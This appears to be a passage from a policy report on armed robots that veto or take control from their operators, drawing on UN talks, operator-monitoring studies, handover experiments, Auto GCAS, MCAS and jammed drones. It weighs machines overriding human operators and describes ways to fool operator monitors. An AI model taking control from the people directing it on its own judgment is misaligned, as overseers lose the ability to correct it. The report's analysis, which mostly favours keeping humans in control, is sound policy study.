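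Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require constant direct human control. Other states may read it more strictly. The agreement was possible only because it allowed both readings, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between Asaro and Cummings.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Many states came wanting to start negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the convention. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations.

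The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cited Swiss radio and television. Russia had told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "elaborate".

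The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument. It will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and a binding protocol remains possible, Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". As of December 2026, governments have agreed on language about human control but haven't bound themselves to it.

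### The American directive

The main US policy is the 2023 version of the defence department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but it doesn't require a human to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, which resembles the second layer of Cummings's certification. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including those that defend bases and ships against sudden attack under an operator's supervision.

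The directive focuses on how the department develops and approves weapons. In a monograph for the US military, Deveraux (2026) identifies the use of autonomous weapons as a gap in the department's policy. He proposes filling it with rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, and stresses the human role in setting a mission's parameters.

### Robots that restrain or remove their operators

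Neither the directive nor the expert group's December 2025 draft contains a rule about a machine that stops its operator or takes control from him, and In den Bosch mentioned none when he summarised the final elements. The diplomats have worried about humans losing control of machines and have treated the human as the safeguard.

The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. A robot that can only veto shots does none of this, so the draft would not cover it. It would cover a robot that could fire after a takeover, probably from the moment someone switched it on. According to the UN's transcript, In den Bosch said on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its primary function.

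The table applies the draft's main control measures to both designs. The draft wasn't written with these robots in mind, so this is only one possible reading.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Robot with only a veto | Robot that can take over and fire |
|---|---|---|
| A human assesses legal obligations within a chain of command | Compatible, since a human still orders each attack | Conflicts, unless the commander assesses the robot's attacks |
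| The people responsible can anticipate and control the effects | Compatible, as long as they know what it will refuse | Hard to meet, since nobody knows when it will take over |
| The system can't significantly change mission parameters without a human | Compatible, though constant refusals could end a mission | Probably conflicts |
| People can deactivate the system in time, or it can deactivate itself | Compatible, since holding fire is a mild form of this | Compatible if the commander keeps an abort switch |

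The ban on changing mission parameters is the greatest obstacle to takeover. A robot that removes its operator and then chooses its own targets has surely changed the mission, though the draft doesn't define a mission parameter, and a defender of takeover could argue that the identity of the person in charge isn't one. Türkiye's reading of the agreed text would partly remove this obstacle. In its statement, Türkiye said it understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a human has authorised beforehand. A commander could then authorise the robot in advance to drive home if its operator collapsed. It would be much harder to argue that this reading covers a decision to shoot.

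The American directive comes closest to the subject of refusal in a passage about failure. If a weapon can't complete an attack in line with the intentions of its commander and operator, it must stop or seek more human input. The directive has no equivalent rule for when those intentions are unlawful.

### A second human on the village road

If ordered to shoot the stone-throwers on the village road, the robot would hold fire and refer the order to the commander, who could cancel it and give the controls to a rested operator.

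She would still have to decide what to do about the man at the culvert. If the army had written a directive that morning, it might have allowed her to fire on anyone who ignored a warning while planting a bomb, which would save her a discussion about the rules. But the army couldn't have known that morning that thirty villagers would be standing in front of the man, or whether he would have a bomb.

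Suppose instead that the commander confirms the order to shoot the crowd. A robot that can only pass decisions to another human then has no one left to ask, unless it can reach the commander's superior. The rested operator can refuse, and is legally expected to if the order is plainly criminal. If she obeys, only a robot veto that no one in the bunker can override will protect the villagers. Sharkey and Asaro could accept such a veto because it would not let a machine decide to kill anyone.

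If jamming cuts the link before the commander answers, the gun does not fire. The convoy leader then has to decide whether to drive over the culvert without knowing what is in it.

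## Whether a robot can tell that an operator is unfit

Before a commander or a robot can replace an unfit operator, someone or something has to detect that he is unfit. Software could do this with two kinds of trigger. A state trigger reacts to the operator's condition, such as fatigue, stress or fixation on one task, and requires sensors on him. An action trigger reacts to what he does, such as ordering an attack that breaks a rule, and requires the robot to interpret what is happening in front of the gun. The 2012 proposal by Gros and colleagues includes both.

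### Why an operator's state doesn't reveal his orders

A bad physical or emotional state is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unlawful order. A calm, rested operator can order the robot to shoot a prisoner because he thinks it will frighten the others, or because his commander told him to, and a heart monitor will show nothing unusual. Another operator may be shaking with anger and still hold fire because he knows the rules.

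In the US Army's 2007 survey in Iraq, some soldiers who screened negative for mental health problems reported misconduct, and most who screened positive reported no needless damage to property. A sensor would have to detect how a soldier felt at the moment he broke a rule, which the survey didn't record.

State triggers are better suited to preventing mistakes. An exhausted operator may misread a blurred picture, and one staring at a gunman may not notice a child beside him. Neither operator intends to break the law, and both might welcome an interruption.

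### What the sensors measure

An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. Someone who is concentrating too narrowly tends to move his eyes less, stare longer at one spot and check fewer parts of the screen. Heart rate rises with stress and effort, but also with coffee or a fever. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity, and software measures the signal's strength at different frequencies. One common index of mental workload divides the strength of slow waves at the front of the head by that of somewhat faster waves further back. Software can also use behaviour, such as missed alarms or head and hand movements.

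None of these signals measures fitness to command a weapon. Researchers usually put people in an easy and a hard situation, or a calm and a stressful one, and train software to tell the recordings apart. The software learns whatever differs between the two situations, which may not be what the researchers intended.

### Detecting attentional tunnelling

The early work most relevant to armed robots concerns attentional tunnelling, a fixation that makes a person ignore alarms. Tessier and Dehais cite a report in which France's air accident investigators blamed it for more than 40 percent of casualties in light aircraft crashes.

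Their example of the robot that turned for home with a failing battery comes from an experiment with an unarmed ground robot. The participants wore an eye tracker and a heart monitor. The experimenters triggered the battery failure while the participants were identifying a target on a video display. Three parts of the screen showed that the robot was driving home, but nine of the 13 participants saw none of them.

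Pizziol, Dehais and Tessier (2011), in *Towards human operator 'state' assessment*, described a way to detect this condition from gaze and heart rate. The software takes five measurements:

- the share of time the operator spends looking at the video
- the number of different screen areas he looks at within a set period
- how often he switches between areas
- his heart rate
- how much his heart rate varies

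Rules written by experts turn these measurements into one score for focus and another for cardiac stress, then combine the two into a score for tunnelling. The method is "fuzzy", meaning that it treats tunnelling as a matter of degree. The tunnelling score sets a green, yellow or red alert.

Tessier and Dehais published the results for two participants. One never understood that the robot was going home, and his alert turned red while he was steering and stayed red. The other noticed, and his alert dropped to yellow and then green within about ten seconds of the conflict ending. Tessier and Dehais say both results match what they observed. But the second participant's alert had also turned red while he was steering, before the battery failed. A robot that took control at the first red alert would have taken it from both participants, including the one who was about to notice the problem himself.

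The likely reason is that the robot had asked the operator to identify a target on the video, which required concentration. An operator deciding whether a man is holding a rifle or a rake should also watch him closely. To distinguish useful concentration from attentional tunnelling, the software must detect whether something more important is happening elsewhere on the screen. It can do this for a battery alarm, which it raised itself, but not for a child it has not recognised in the camera feed.

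Régis, Dehais and colleagues (2014) went further in *Formal Detection of Attentional Tunneling in Human Operator-Automation Interactions*, where software learned the rules from recordings. They collected data from 23 participants, trained the software on 18 of them and reported that it also worked on four others. This test was important because a detector has to work on new operators. But four people are too few to establish an error rate, since a detector that worked on only half of all people would still work on all four about one time in 16.

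### Recent studies of pilots and drone operators

Researchers have since moved towards measuring brain activity. According to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, the US defence department has increasingly invested in monitoring operators in real time with eye tracking and EEG. *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems*, a 2025 review, cites several studies that used brain sensors on drone pilots.

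One of the more realistic tests took place in a light aircraft. Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring pilots’ mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression*, reanalysed recordings from pilots who wore six electrodes during two circuits of an airfield. Each pilot watched an instructor fly the first circuit, which counted as low workload, and flew the second himself, which counted as high workload. For the 17 pilots with usable data, the software assigned two-second stretches of the recording to the right circuit 84.6 percent of the time on average. An earlier analysis of the same experiment had reached 70 percent.

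This is a good result for a noisy, vibrating cockpit, but it is weak evidence that software can detect unfit operators. Haseeb and colleagues trained and tested the software separately on each pilot, so it always had examples from that pilot's own flight. With the chosen settings, it was about 97 percent accurate for one pilot and 60 percent for another. Every pilot watched first and flew second, as Haseeb and colleagues acknowledge, so the software may have learned to tell earlier recordings from later ones, or to detect the muscle activity of someone using the controls. The pilots with high workload were also doing their job properly, so a high reading did not mean that anyone should replace them.

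Software sometimes performs well on pilots it was not trained on. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* cites a simulator study in which software detected workload in such pilots with 82.6 percent accuracy. It also cites a simulator study in which software distinguished fatigue, workload, distraction and a normal state in seven pilots with 75 percent accuracy.

Predicting how well someone will perform is closer to what an army needs. For *I think, therefore I hit*, Hamann, Schön and Carstengerdes (2026) recorded the brain activity of 26 volunteers at the German Aerospace Center as they did a memory exercise and played six two-minute rounds of Space Fortress, a game in which the player steers a ship, fires at a fortress and dodges mines. The game requires some of the skills needed to fly an aircraft or a drone. Brain activity predicted the game scores "reasonably well", even when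 the recordings came from the memory exercise. The researchers made these predictions only after the experiment, and they write that there is still "no valid or reliable method" for assessing or predicting operators' performance from such data.

Hamann and colleagues also explain that performance alone is a poor guide, because a person can reason badly and get a good result, or the reverse. Similarly, an operator who hits a lawful target may have fired without checking who it was.

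These studies measured workload, fatigue, attention or a game score, and none measured whether a person could recognise an unlawful order or refuse to give one. In Space Fortress, a player would, if anything, score higher for shooting quickly.

### Accuracy on people the software has not seen

Armies regularly train new operators, so a detector that needs hours of labelled recordings from each one would be expensive. A stricter test is to train the detector on all participants except one, test it on the person left out, and repeat for each participant.

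*Synheart Capacity* (2026) reports such a test on physiological recordings from 21 people. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the software recognises a stressed person as stressed and how often it recognises an unstressed person as unstressed. The average balanced accuracy for stress was 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. The result ranged from 0.98 for one person to 0.51 for another.

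Models in other studies also did worse on people they were not trained on. In *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025), average accuracy on such people was 0.71, 0.632 and 0.499 on three sets of recordings, considerably lower than in ordinary tests. In *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2025), a model's F1 score fell from 0.426 on familiar people to 0.307 on unfamiliar ones. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

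The participants in these tests weren't weapon operators, and soldiers with the same training might differ less from one another. But each operator also changes over time. *How Can Physiological Computing Benefit Human-Robot Interaction?*, a 2020 review, warns that such software rarely performs as well when the task, the person or even the session changes. Moving from a quiet laboratory to a bunker under attack changes all three. Even in air traffic control, where a lapse of attention can kill hundreds of people, the 2026 review *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* found no study that had developed a predictive model of vigilance and validated it on live operational data.

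### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms if unfit operators are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator is unfit during 1 hour in every 1,000, and that a detector catches 90 percent of unfit hours and wrongly flags 5 percent of fit ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.925, far above the 0.70 in *Synheart Capacity*.

In 100,000 hours of operation, the operator would be unfit for 100 hours, and the detector would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 hours in which the operator was fit. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8 percent, would be correct. If the robot took over at every alarm, it would remove about 55 fit operators for each unfit one. Over an eight-hour shift, a fit operator would have about a one in three chance of losing control at least once, assuming false alarms are independent from hour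 to hour.

A detector that catches 90 percent of unfit hours can wrongly flag only about 1 fit hour in 1,100 if even half of its alarms are to be correct.

The result changes if an alarm only prompts a second human to check on the operator. Suppose the second human removes 80 percent of the unfit operators she checks and 2 percent of the fit ones.

| In 100,000 operator-hours | Robot takes over at every alarm | Second human checks every alarm |
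|---|---|---|
| Unfit hours in which the operator loses control | 90 | 72 |
| Unfit hours missed | 10 | 28 |
| Fit hours in which the operator loses control | 4,995 | about 100 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 1.8% | about 42% |

The second human misses 18 unfit hours that the robot would have caught, but she prevents nearly 4,900 wrongful removals. If each check took two minutes, all of them would take about 170 hours, a small fraction of the 100,000 hours. The larger danger is that she stops taking the alarms seriously. After 50 false ones, she may glance at the operator, see him sitting upright and cancel the alarm. Automation bias could also have the opposite effect, leading her to remove him because the robot flagged him as unfit.

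A false alarm does even less harm if the software responds by helping the operator. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* gives the example of a drone operator who stops looking at the relevant part of the picture. The system highlights that part for him, so a false alarm would only put an unnecessary box on the screen. If his workload stays high, the system filters the information he receives.

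The detector is also more useful when there is already a reason for concern. Suppose operators who have not slept for two nights are unfit during 1 hour in 5. About 82 percent of the same detector's alarms would then be correct. But an army that knows an operator hasn't slept for two nights doesn't need to measure his pulse. A check of the duty roster should have kept the man directing the robot on the village road from starting work.

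### Who sets the threshold

Software that scores how unfit an operator seems needs a threshold above which it flags the operator. A lower threshold catches more unfit operators but also flags more fit ones. An engineer can measure this trade-off, but deciding how many fit operators may lose control of the robot to stop one unfit operator is a moral and military choice.

The manufacturer is a poor choice to set the threshold, because it wants the product to look accurate. So is the commander during a mission, who may raise the threshold when everyone is exhausted and she has no replacements. It would be safer for a medical or safety authority to set it beforehand and tell operators the error rates. That authority could set different thresholds for different responses. A modest score might be enough to have a colleague check on the operator, but locking the operator out of the controls should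 require much stronger evidence.

A single threshold may also treat people unequally. Some people have fast heart rates or take medicine that slows the heart, and an eye tracker may work less well through thick glasses. Developers can try to correct for such differences. *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection* (Song, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fatigue detector for air traffic controllers that includes calibration across people. An army could also record each operator while he is rested and compare later readings with that recording. But if it made the recording during a hard month, the software would treat exhaustion as normal.

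### The operator's right to object

An operator who knows he is fit should be able to contest an alarm. If he is accused of breaking a rule, he can point to the target and give his reasons, but a tunnelling score of 0.8 is much harder to contest. The software would at least have to show which measurements raised the score, so he could explain that he was staring at the video because a man was reaching into a bag.

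The operator's objection alone can't cancel the alarm, since an exhausted person often misjudges how exhausted he is. The dispute should go to the second human, who could talk to the operator and perhaps give him a short reaction test. The operator could keep control in the meantime, because the alarm alone is no reason to think his next order will be unlawful. If he gives an unlawful order, a veto on the gun can block it.

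Operators also need a way to contest an alarm afterwards. If false alarms stay on their records and affect their promotion, they have a strong reason to defeat the sensors.

### How people could fool the detector

These monitors might not be difficult to defeat. An operator who knows that the software counts how many parts of the screen he looks at can flick his eyes around the display every few seconds. He can also loosen an electrode or move out of the eye tracker's view. The designers then have to decide how the system should treat a missing signal. If it counts as a sign of fitness, operators will unplug the sensor. If it counts as a sign of unfitness, a loose wire can remove a good operator, and a reluctant one can pull the wire to get himself relieved.

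An enemy could try to make fit operators look unfit. Armies already use repeated false attacks at night to keep each other awake, and these would also raise operators' heart rates. If the system monitors the operator's state, the attacks could set off an alarm that takes the operator off the gun just before the real attack. Someone who broke into the sensor system could set off the same alarm without staging any false attacks. An alarm that only summons a second human would give the enemy a distraction, while one that makes the robot take over would let the enemy choose when the operator loses control.

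### What an action trigger needs

With an action trigger, the robot doesn't have to guess the operator's state of mind, but it must itself recognise that his order is unlawful. When he orders it to fire on the stone-throwers, the software has to determine whom the shot would hit, what that person is doing, whether that endangers anyone's life and whether there is time for a warning. A heart monitor on the operator can't provide any of this information. These judgements are much harder than automatic ground-collision avoidance, which compares an aircraft's path with the terrain.

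Gros and colleagues acknowledged that their software could not yet observe the operator. For their planned simulation they were therefore writing evaluations of particular actions in advance, so that the robot could detect unwanted behaviour. This is feasible in a simulation, where the experimenters decide who is a civilian and which order is wrong. On a real road, the robot would have to establish those facts before it could apply any evaluation. (How well machines can judge distinction and proportionality is a separate question.)

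The trigger is easier to build for breaches of procedure, because the robot's records contain much of the evidence. The software can check whether it has played a warning through its loudspeaker, whether a second person has verified the target and whether the gun is pointing within the approved area. If the rules of engagement require any of these, the software can detect a breach without having to understand the scene. It would miss an unlawful order from an operator who had followed the procedure.

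Unlawful orders are presumably rare too, so the earlier arithmetic also applies to action triggers. If 1 order in 1,000 were unlawful and the software made errors at the same rates as the detector in the example, about 98 percent of its refusals would block lawful orders. But a second human can review a refusal more easily than a state alarm, because she can use the order, the video and the rule to decide whether the robot was right about a specific shot, instead of having to judge whether the operator is tired.

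The two triggers could work together if the operator's state affected only how closely the system checked his orders. The robot might accept an order that its software rated slightly doubtful from a rested operator, but would send the same order to the commander first if the operator had been awake for two nights. A false alarm about his state would then delay some of his shots, but he would keep control of the robot.

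## What happens when control passes between operator and robot

Even if the software detects that an operator has missed something or is about to break a rule, the transfer of control can go wrong. The operator may not notice that the robot has taken over, or may notice and try to take back control. The best evidence comes from unarmed robots in laboratories and from aircraft, where automatic systems already take control from pilots.

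### The robot that turned for home

The failing-battery experiment, which Mercier and colleagues ran with 14 people, comes closest to a takeover. The robot turned for home while its operator was busy identifying a target. On the screen, the battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode display blinked from "manual" to "supervised", and green text announced the return to base.

Ten of the 14 operators carried on with the target and didn't understand why the robot was resisting them. Nine of those ten were still in conflict with it after 50 seconds. The other four took between 6 and 35 seconds to understand.

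An eye tracker recorded where they looked. Seven of the ten looked at one or more of the three changes, and two looked at both the new mode and the return-to-base text. All four who understood had looked at the battery icon and at least one other change. Apparently they needed to see both what the robot was doing and why. An operator whose gun suddenly stops working would probably need the same two pieces of information.

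Mercier and colleagues then repeated the scenario with 12 people and a different alert. The software replaced the video for four seconds with a message saying that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Ten of the 12 gave up control at once. One took 26 seconds to release the robot completely, and another had still not done so after 50 seconds. Both said they had understood the message but wanted to stay near the targets because they thought the battery would last long enough.

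An explanation can therefore help an operator who doesn't know what is happening, but it may not persuade one who knows and disagrees. The operator who orders the robot to fire on stone-throwers can see the crowd, so he is more like the two who held on than the ten who let go.

### How much the battery experiments show

*Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) describes the same scenario more fully. The experimenters randomly assigned 23 staff from two French aerospace institutes to see the message or not. Only 1 of the 11 people who saw it persisted with the target, compared with 8 of the 12 who didn't. If the message had made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 100. The message group was also calmer during the battery failure, when their heart rates averaged less than 2 beats a minute above resting, while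 the other group's averaged more than 11 above.

The two papers probably share many participants, so it makes more sense to count them as one experiment. The samples are also too small for a precise estimate. If 10 of 12 people let go, the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 98 percent.

It is also unclear which part of the intervention worked. The message group lost the video, read a plain explanation where they had been looking, and had a robot that stood still while the message was displayed. The other group saw only the small changes at the edges of the display, and their robot kept moving. A large message over the video might have worked as well without hiding anything.

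The operators had good reasons to give up control. Before the mission, the experimenters told them to let the robot go home immediately if the battery ran low, and had them practise this once. The message reminded them of a rule they had already accepted, and obeying it meant only leaving an exercise unfinished. They could also retake control at any time by moving the joystick. Nobody tested how people react when they are locked out of the controls, or when the robot accuses them of wrongdoing.

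Even experienced people sometimes persist despite such a warning. Dehais and colleagues cite an earlier flight-simulator experiment in which 2 of 13 pilots who received a similar one knowingly continued a dangerous landing. The researchers recommend removing information only when ordinary alerts have failed, because even a short gap can be dangerous. With an armed robot, a child could walk in front of the gun in four seconds, so the software would have to keep the gun from firing while it hid the video.

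Researchers also can't reliably produce this kind of surprise. Rihet, Clodic and colleagues (2024) tried to induce it with a new laboratory task in *A controlled human-robot interaction experimental setup for physiological data acquisition*. The task made people concentrate hard but hadn't yet surprised them. The strong effect in the French experiments may therefore depend on details such as the timing of the failure and the layout of the screen.

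### A choice that the operators didn't see

*Human-Robot Systems Facing Ethical Conflicts* (Collart, Gateau and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which a machine faced something closer to a moral choice than in the battery experiments, where the robot acted on a fact about itself. The 22 participants supervised ten simulated aircraft over a city while managing flight settings and memorising instructions. Then one aircraft was damaged and had to crash. Sometimes both possible crash sites were empty, and sometimes both were inhabited. The screen showed which site the aircraft would choose by default, and the participant could confirm that choice, change it or leave it to the machine.

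Only one participant let the machine choose the site, but most of the others weren't rejecting its advice. The eye tracker showed that 19 of the 22 never saw the machine's default choice. The researchers had predicted distrust, but at most three participants could have weighed the machine's choice against their own, too few to support any conclusion about trust. The task also asked participants to choose a site, so most may have been doing what they thought was their job. Collart and colleagues left the question of distrust open and listed the poor design of the decision window among the experiment's limits.

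Participants took an average of 14.1 seconds to choose between inhabited sites and 11.9 seconds to choose between empty ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The order of the two cases affected response times, possibly because the first crash surprised the participants. So the experiment doesn't show that people deliberate longer when lives are at stake, either.

Designs where the machine acts unless the operator objects can be dangerous, because an operator's silence could mean that he agrees, that he hasn't looked or that he has fainted, and the software would treat all three as permission. A falling aircraft needs a default action because it has to land somewhere, but a gun can always hold fire by default.

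### Robots that protest

A robot can also try to change the operator's mind while leaving him in control. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz and his colleagues at Tufts University tested this with a small humanoid robot and three towers of drink cans. Participants thought they were testing the robot's understanding of speech. They had to order it to knock down at least one tower, and the experimenters told them that more was better. The robot had "just built" the red tower. If a participant kept ordering it to knock that one down, it objected, then pleaded, then knelt and appeared to sob, before obeying the fourth order.

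In the first of these experiments, about half of the people who met with a protest spared the red tower, while everyone in a group without protest knocked it down. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, found no significant difference between a humanoid robot and one that didn't look human. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, then compared spoken protest with text on a laptop. Eight of 21 students spared the tower when the robot spoke, and 11 of 21 did when it wrote. The difference was well within what chance would produce. (The paper concludes that speech probably caused slightly more hesitation, although its own counts lean the other way.)

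The text result is relevant to armed robots, because a robot ten kilometres from its operator will object on a screen. But the later experiment had no group without protest, so the evidence that protest works at all comes from the earlier one. The experimenters also assigned participants to groups by the day they came in, and discarded the data of 11 of the 53 because of technical faults.

Pity is a more likely explanation than moral argument. The robot asked people to spare its own work, and four of the six students who gave a reason in the spoken condition mentioned its emotional display. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes similar results from experiments by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University, where people felt guiltier about shaking a robot if it made crying sounds. An army is unlikely to want its operators to hold fire because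 they feel sorry for the robot. The experiments don't test whether an operator would listen to a robot that objected on behalf of the people in front of it.

Newer studies have examined how a robot should word its refusal. In *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2025), Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated an experiment that had originally involved only 31 engineering students. They had 200 people watch online videos in which a man, after his teammate leaves the room, asks a robot to do something improper, such as tamper with payment codes. The viewers preferred replies in direct, formal language, and some found hints and chummy phrasing irritating or uncanny. However, someone whose own order was refused might judge the same words differently than these bystanders did, and the study didn't measure whether such a person would drop the order.

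*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) combined simulated robots with ratings of short written scenes. People rated a refusal as most trustworthy when the robot offered an alternative, such as fetching a trolley for a load too heavy to carry. An armed robot could similarly refuse to fire and offer to play a warning through its loudspeaker. In the simulation, robots whose software removed the option to obey dangerous orders never carried one out, while other safety methods tended to make the robots too cautious. But the simulation gave each robot an estimate of the danger, and making that estimate would be the main difficulty on a real street.

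If a protest fails, someone still has to decide whether the robot obeys. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues for a chain of command that lets the user who gave the order override the objection. That may suit a household robot that refuses to fetch a beer. With an armed robot, it would leave the final decision to the person whose order caused the protest, and in the can experiments about half of such people insisted on their order.

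### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

Some military pilots already fly aircraft with software that can take control without the pilot's approval. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. The software uses satellite positioning and a stored terrain map to project where the aircraft is heading. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software rolls it upright and puts it into a climb.

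The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, says in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* that it waits until the last instant to take control, so that it doesn't interfere with pilots who are flying low on purpose. On the F-35, it first prompts the pilot to act, takes over if there is no response, and then returns control, according to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override it.

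Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre in an F-16, and the system took over and recovered the aircraft.

By July 2020 the laboratory credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. A later, undated page, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. According to the page, the system can prevent 98 percent of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and such crashes cause three quarters of F-16 deaths. These figures come from the developer and don't include how often the system pulled up needlessly. But the individual saves are convincing, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would very probably have died without the system. The Air Force was still maintaining it on its F-16s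 in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

The system takes control from a pilot who may be unconscious, disoriented or fixated on a target, but it doesn't monitor him. It reacts only to the aircraft's path, so it avoids the false alarms that make operator monitoring unreliable.

It also works because pilots almost always share the software's goal of not flying into a hillside, and one who wakes up in a climbing aircraft will be glad the software took over. He also gets control back in a position that leaves him time to work out what happened. To do the same, an armed robot would have to return control with its tracks stopped and its gun blocked, and keep the gun blocked until the operator has had time to look around.

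### What went wrong with MCAS

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also took control from pilots to prevent an accident, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing installed the software to make its 737 MAX airliner handle like older 737s. If a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the airflow, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

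On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, pushed the nose down. The captain raised it again with a switch on his control column, and after five seconds MCAS pushed it down again. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing the controls to his first officer, who did less to counter it. The aircraft hit the sea, and all 189 people on board died.

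Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 report. MCAS depended on a single sensor, which a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. Boeing had misjudged how pilots would respond and had left MCAS out of their manuals and training. The committee also criticised the airline's maintenance records and the crew's coordination. Another crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using and landed safely.

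Boeing had told airlines how to respond before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's accident investigators concluded in 2022 that MCAS had caused the crash by acting on false sensor data. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and that the Ethiopian report should have said so.

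The dispute is partly about how much a designer may expect from someone who is fighting a machine for control. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. The airline crews also had alarms and false instrument readings to deal with. Pilots and software could repeatedly take control of the tail from each other, an arrangement that Mercier and colleagues had called competition and considered dangerous.

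The US aviation regulator let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. Designers of an armed robot could borrow all three changes. For instance, if a robot blocks a shot and a second human corrects it, the robot shouldn't block the same shot again on the same evidence.

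Unlike a drowsy F-16 pilot, the 737 MAX crews were alert and flying correctly when MCAS intervened. They wanted the safe angle of flight that MCAS was designed to achieve, but that did not protect anyone because MCAS was acting on wrong information.

### How jamming transfers control in Ukraine

The weapons that most often pass control to a machine today do so without any assessment of the operator. If jamming cuts the link to one of the newer Ukrainian drones after its pilot has locked on to a target, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, even though nobody decided to take away that power.

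The software on the Ukrainian drones flies the final approach whether the pilot is rested or exhausted, so the drones provide no evidence that a machine can recognise an unfit operator or that operators accept being removed.

In this report's terms the transfer isn't a takeover, because the pilot agreed to it when he locked on. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so much less can change after he agrees than after a commander approves an attack the day before. But a person can still walk about 25 metres in that time. A soldier might climb out of the targeted vehicle with his hands up, or a civilian might run to help the driver. The pilot would have a duty to break off the attack if he saw this, but he no longer has a link to the drone, and its software will keep following the vehicle.

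The pilot's decision covers less of what the drone does if the software can do more on its own. If the drone loses the vehicle he locked onto behind some trees and attacks a different one, he did not choose that vehicle or the people in it. The same applies to a drone that starts looking for targets when its signal fails, because jamming would then transfer the choice of target to the software without the pilot's agreement.

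The alternative is for the drone to abort when the link fails. That is safer for civilians near the target, but it would let an enemy protect any vehicle with a jammer, so armies have little reason to accept it. CSIS estimated a much higher success rate for autonomous navigation, which explains the pressure to let the drone continue without the link. That estimate counts successful strikes and doesn't show how many of them the pilot would have called off if he could.

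To avoid losing the link, both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't block it, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. A ground robot can deal with a lost link more easily, because it can stop. The robot on the village road could keep its gun from firing and wait for the signal to return, and the army would lose a patrol at worst.

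### Which conditions a lethal decision meets

The fighter's rescue and the airliner's crash differed in six conditions. The table applies the same conditions to the drone and to two things an armed robot might do to its operator.

| Condition | Auto GCAS | MCAS in the crashes | Drone after jamming | Robot blocks a shot | Robot takes over and fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and machine share the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the pilot would now abort | Not if he means to break the rules | Not if he refuses to fire |
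| The machine can establish the facts | Usually | No | It can follow the target, but may miss a surrender | For simple rules | Rarely |
| The right action is clear once the facts are | Yes, climb | Yes, leave the nose alone | No | Yes, hold fire | Seldom |
| A mistake does little harm | Usually | No | No | Usually | No |
| The operator gets control back in time to correct a mistake | Yes | Briefly, then he loses it again | No | Usually | No |
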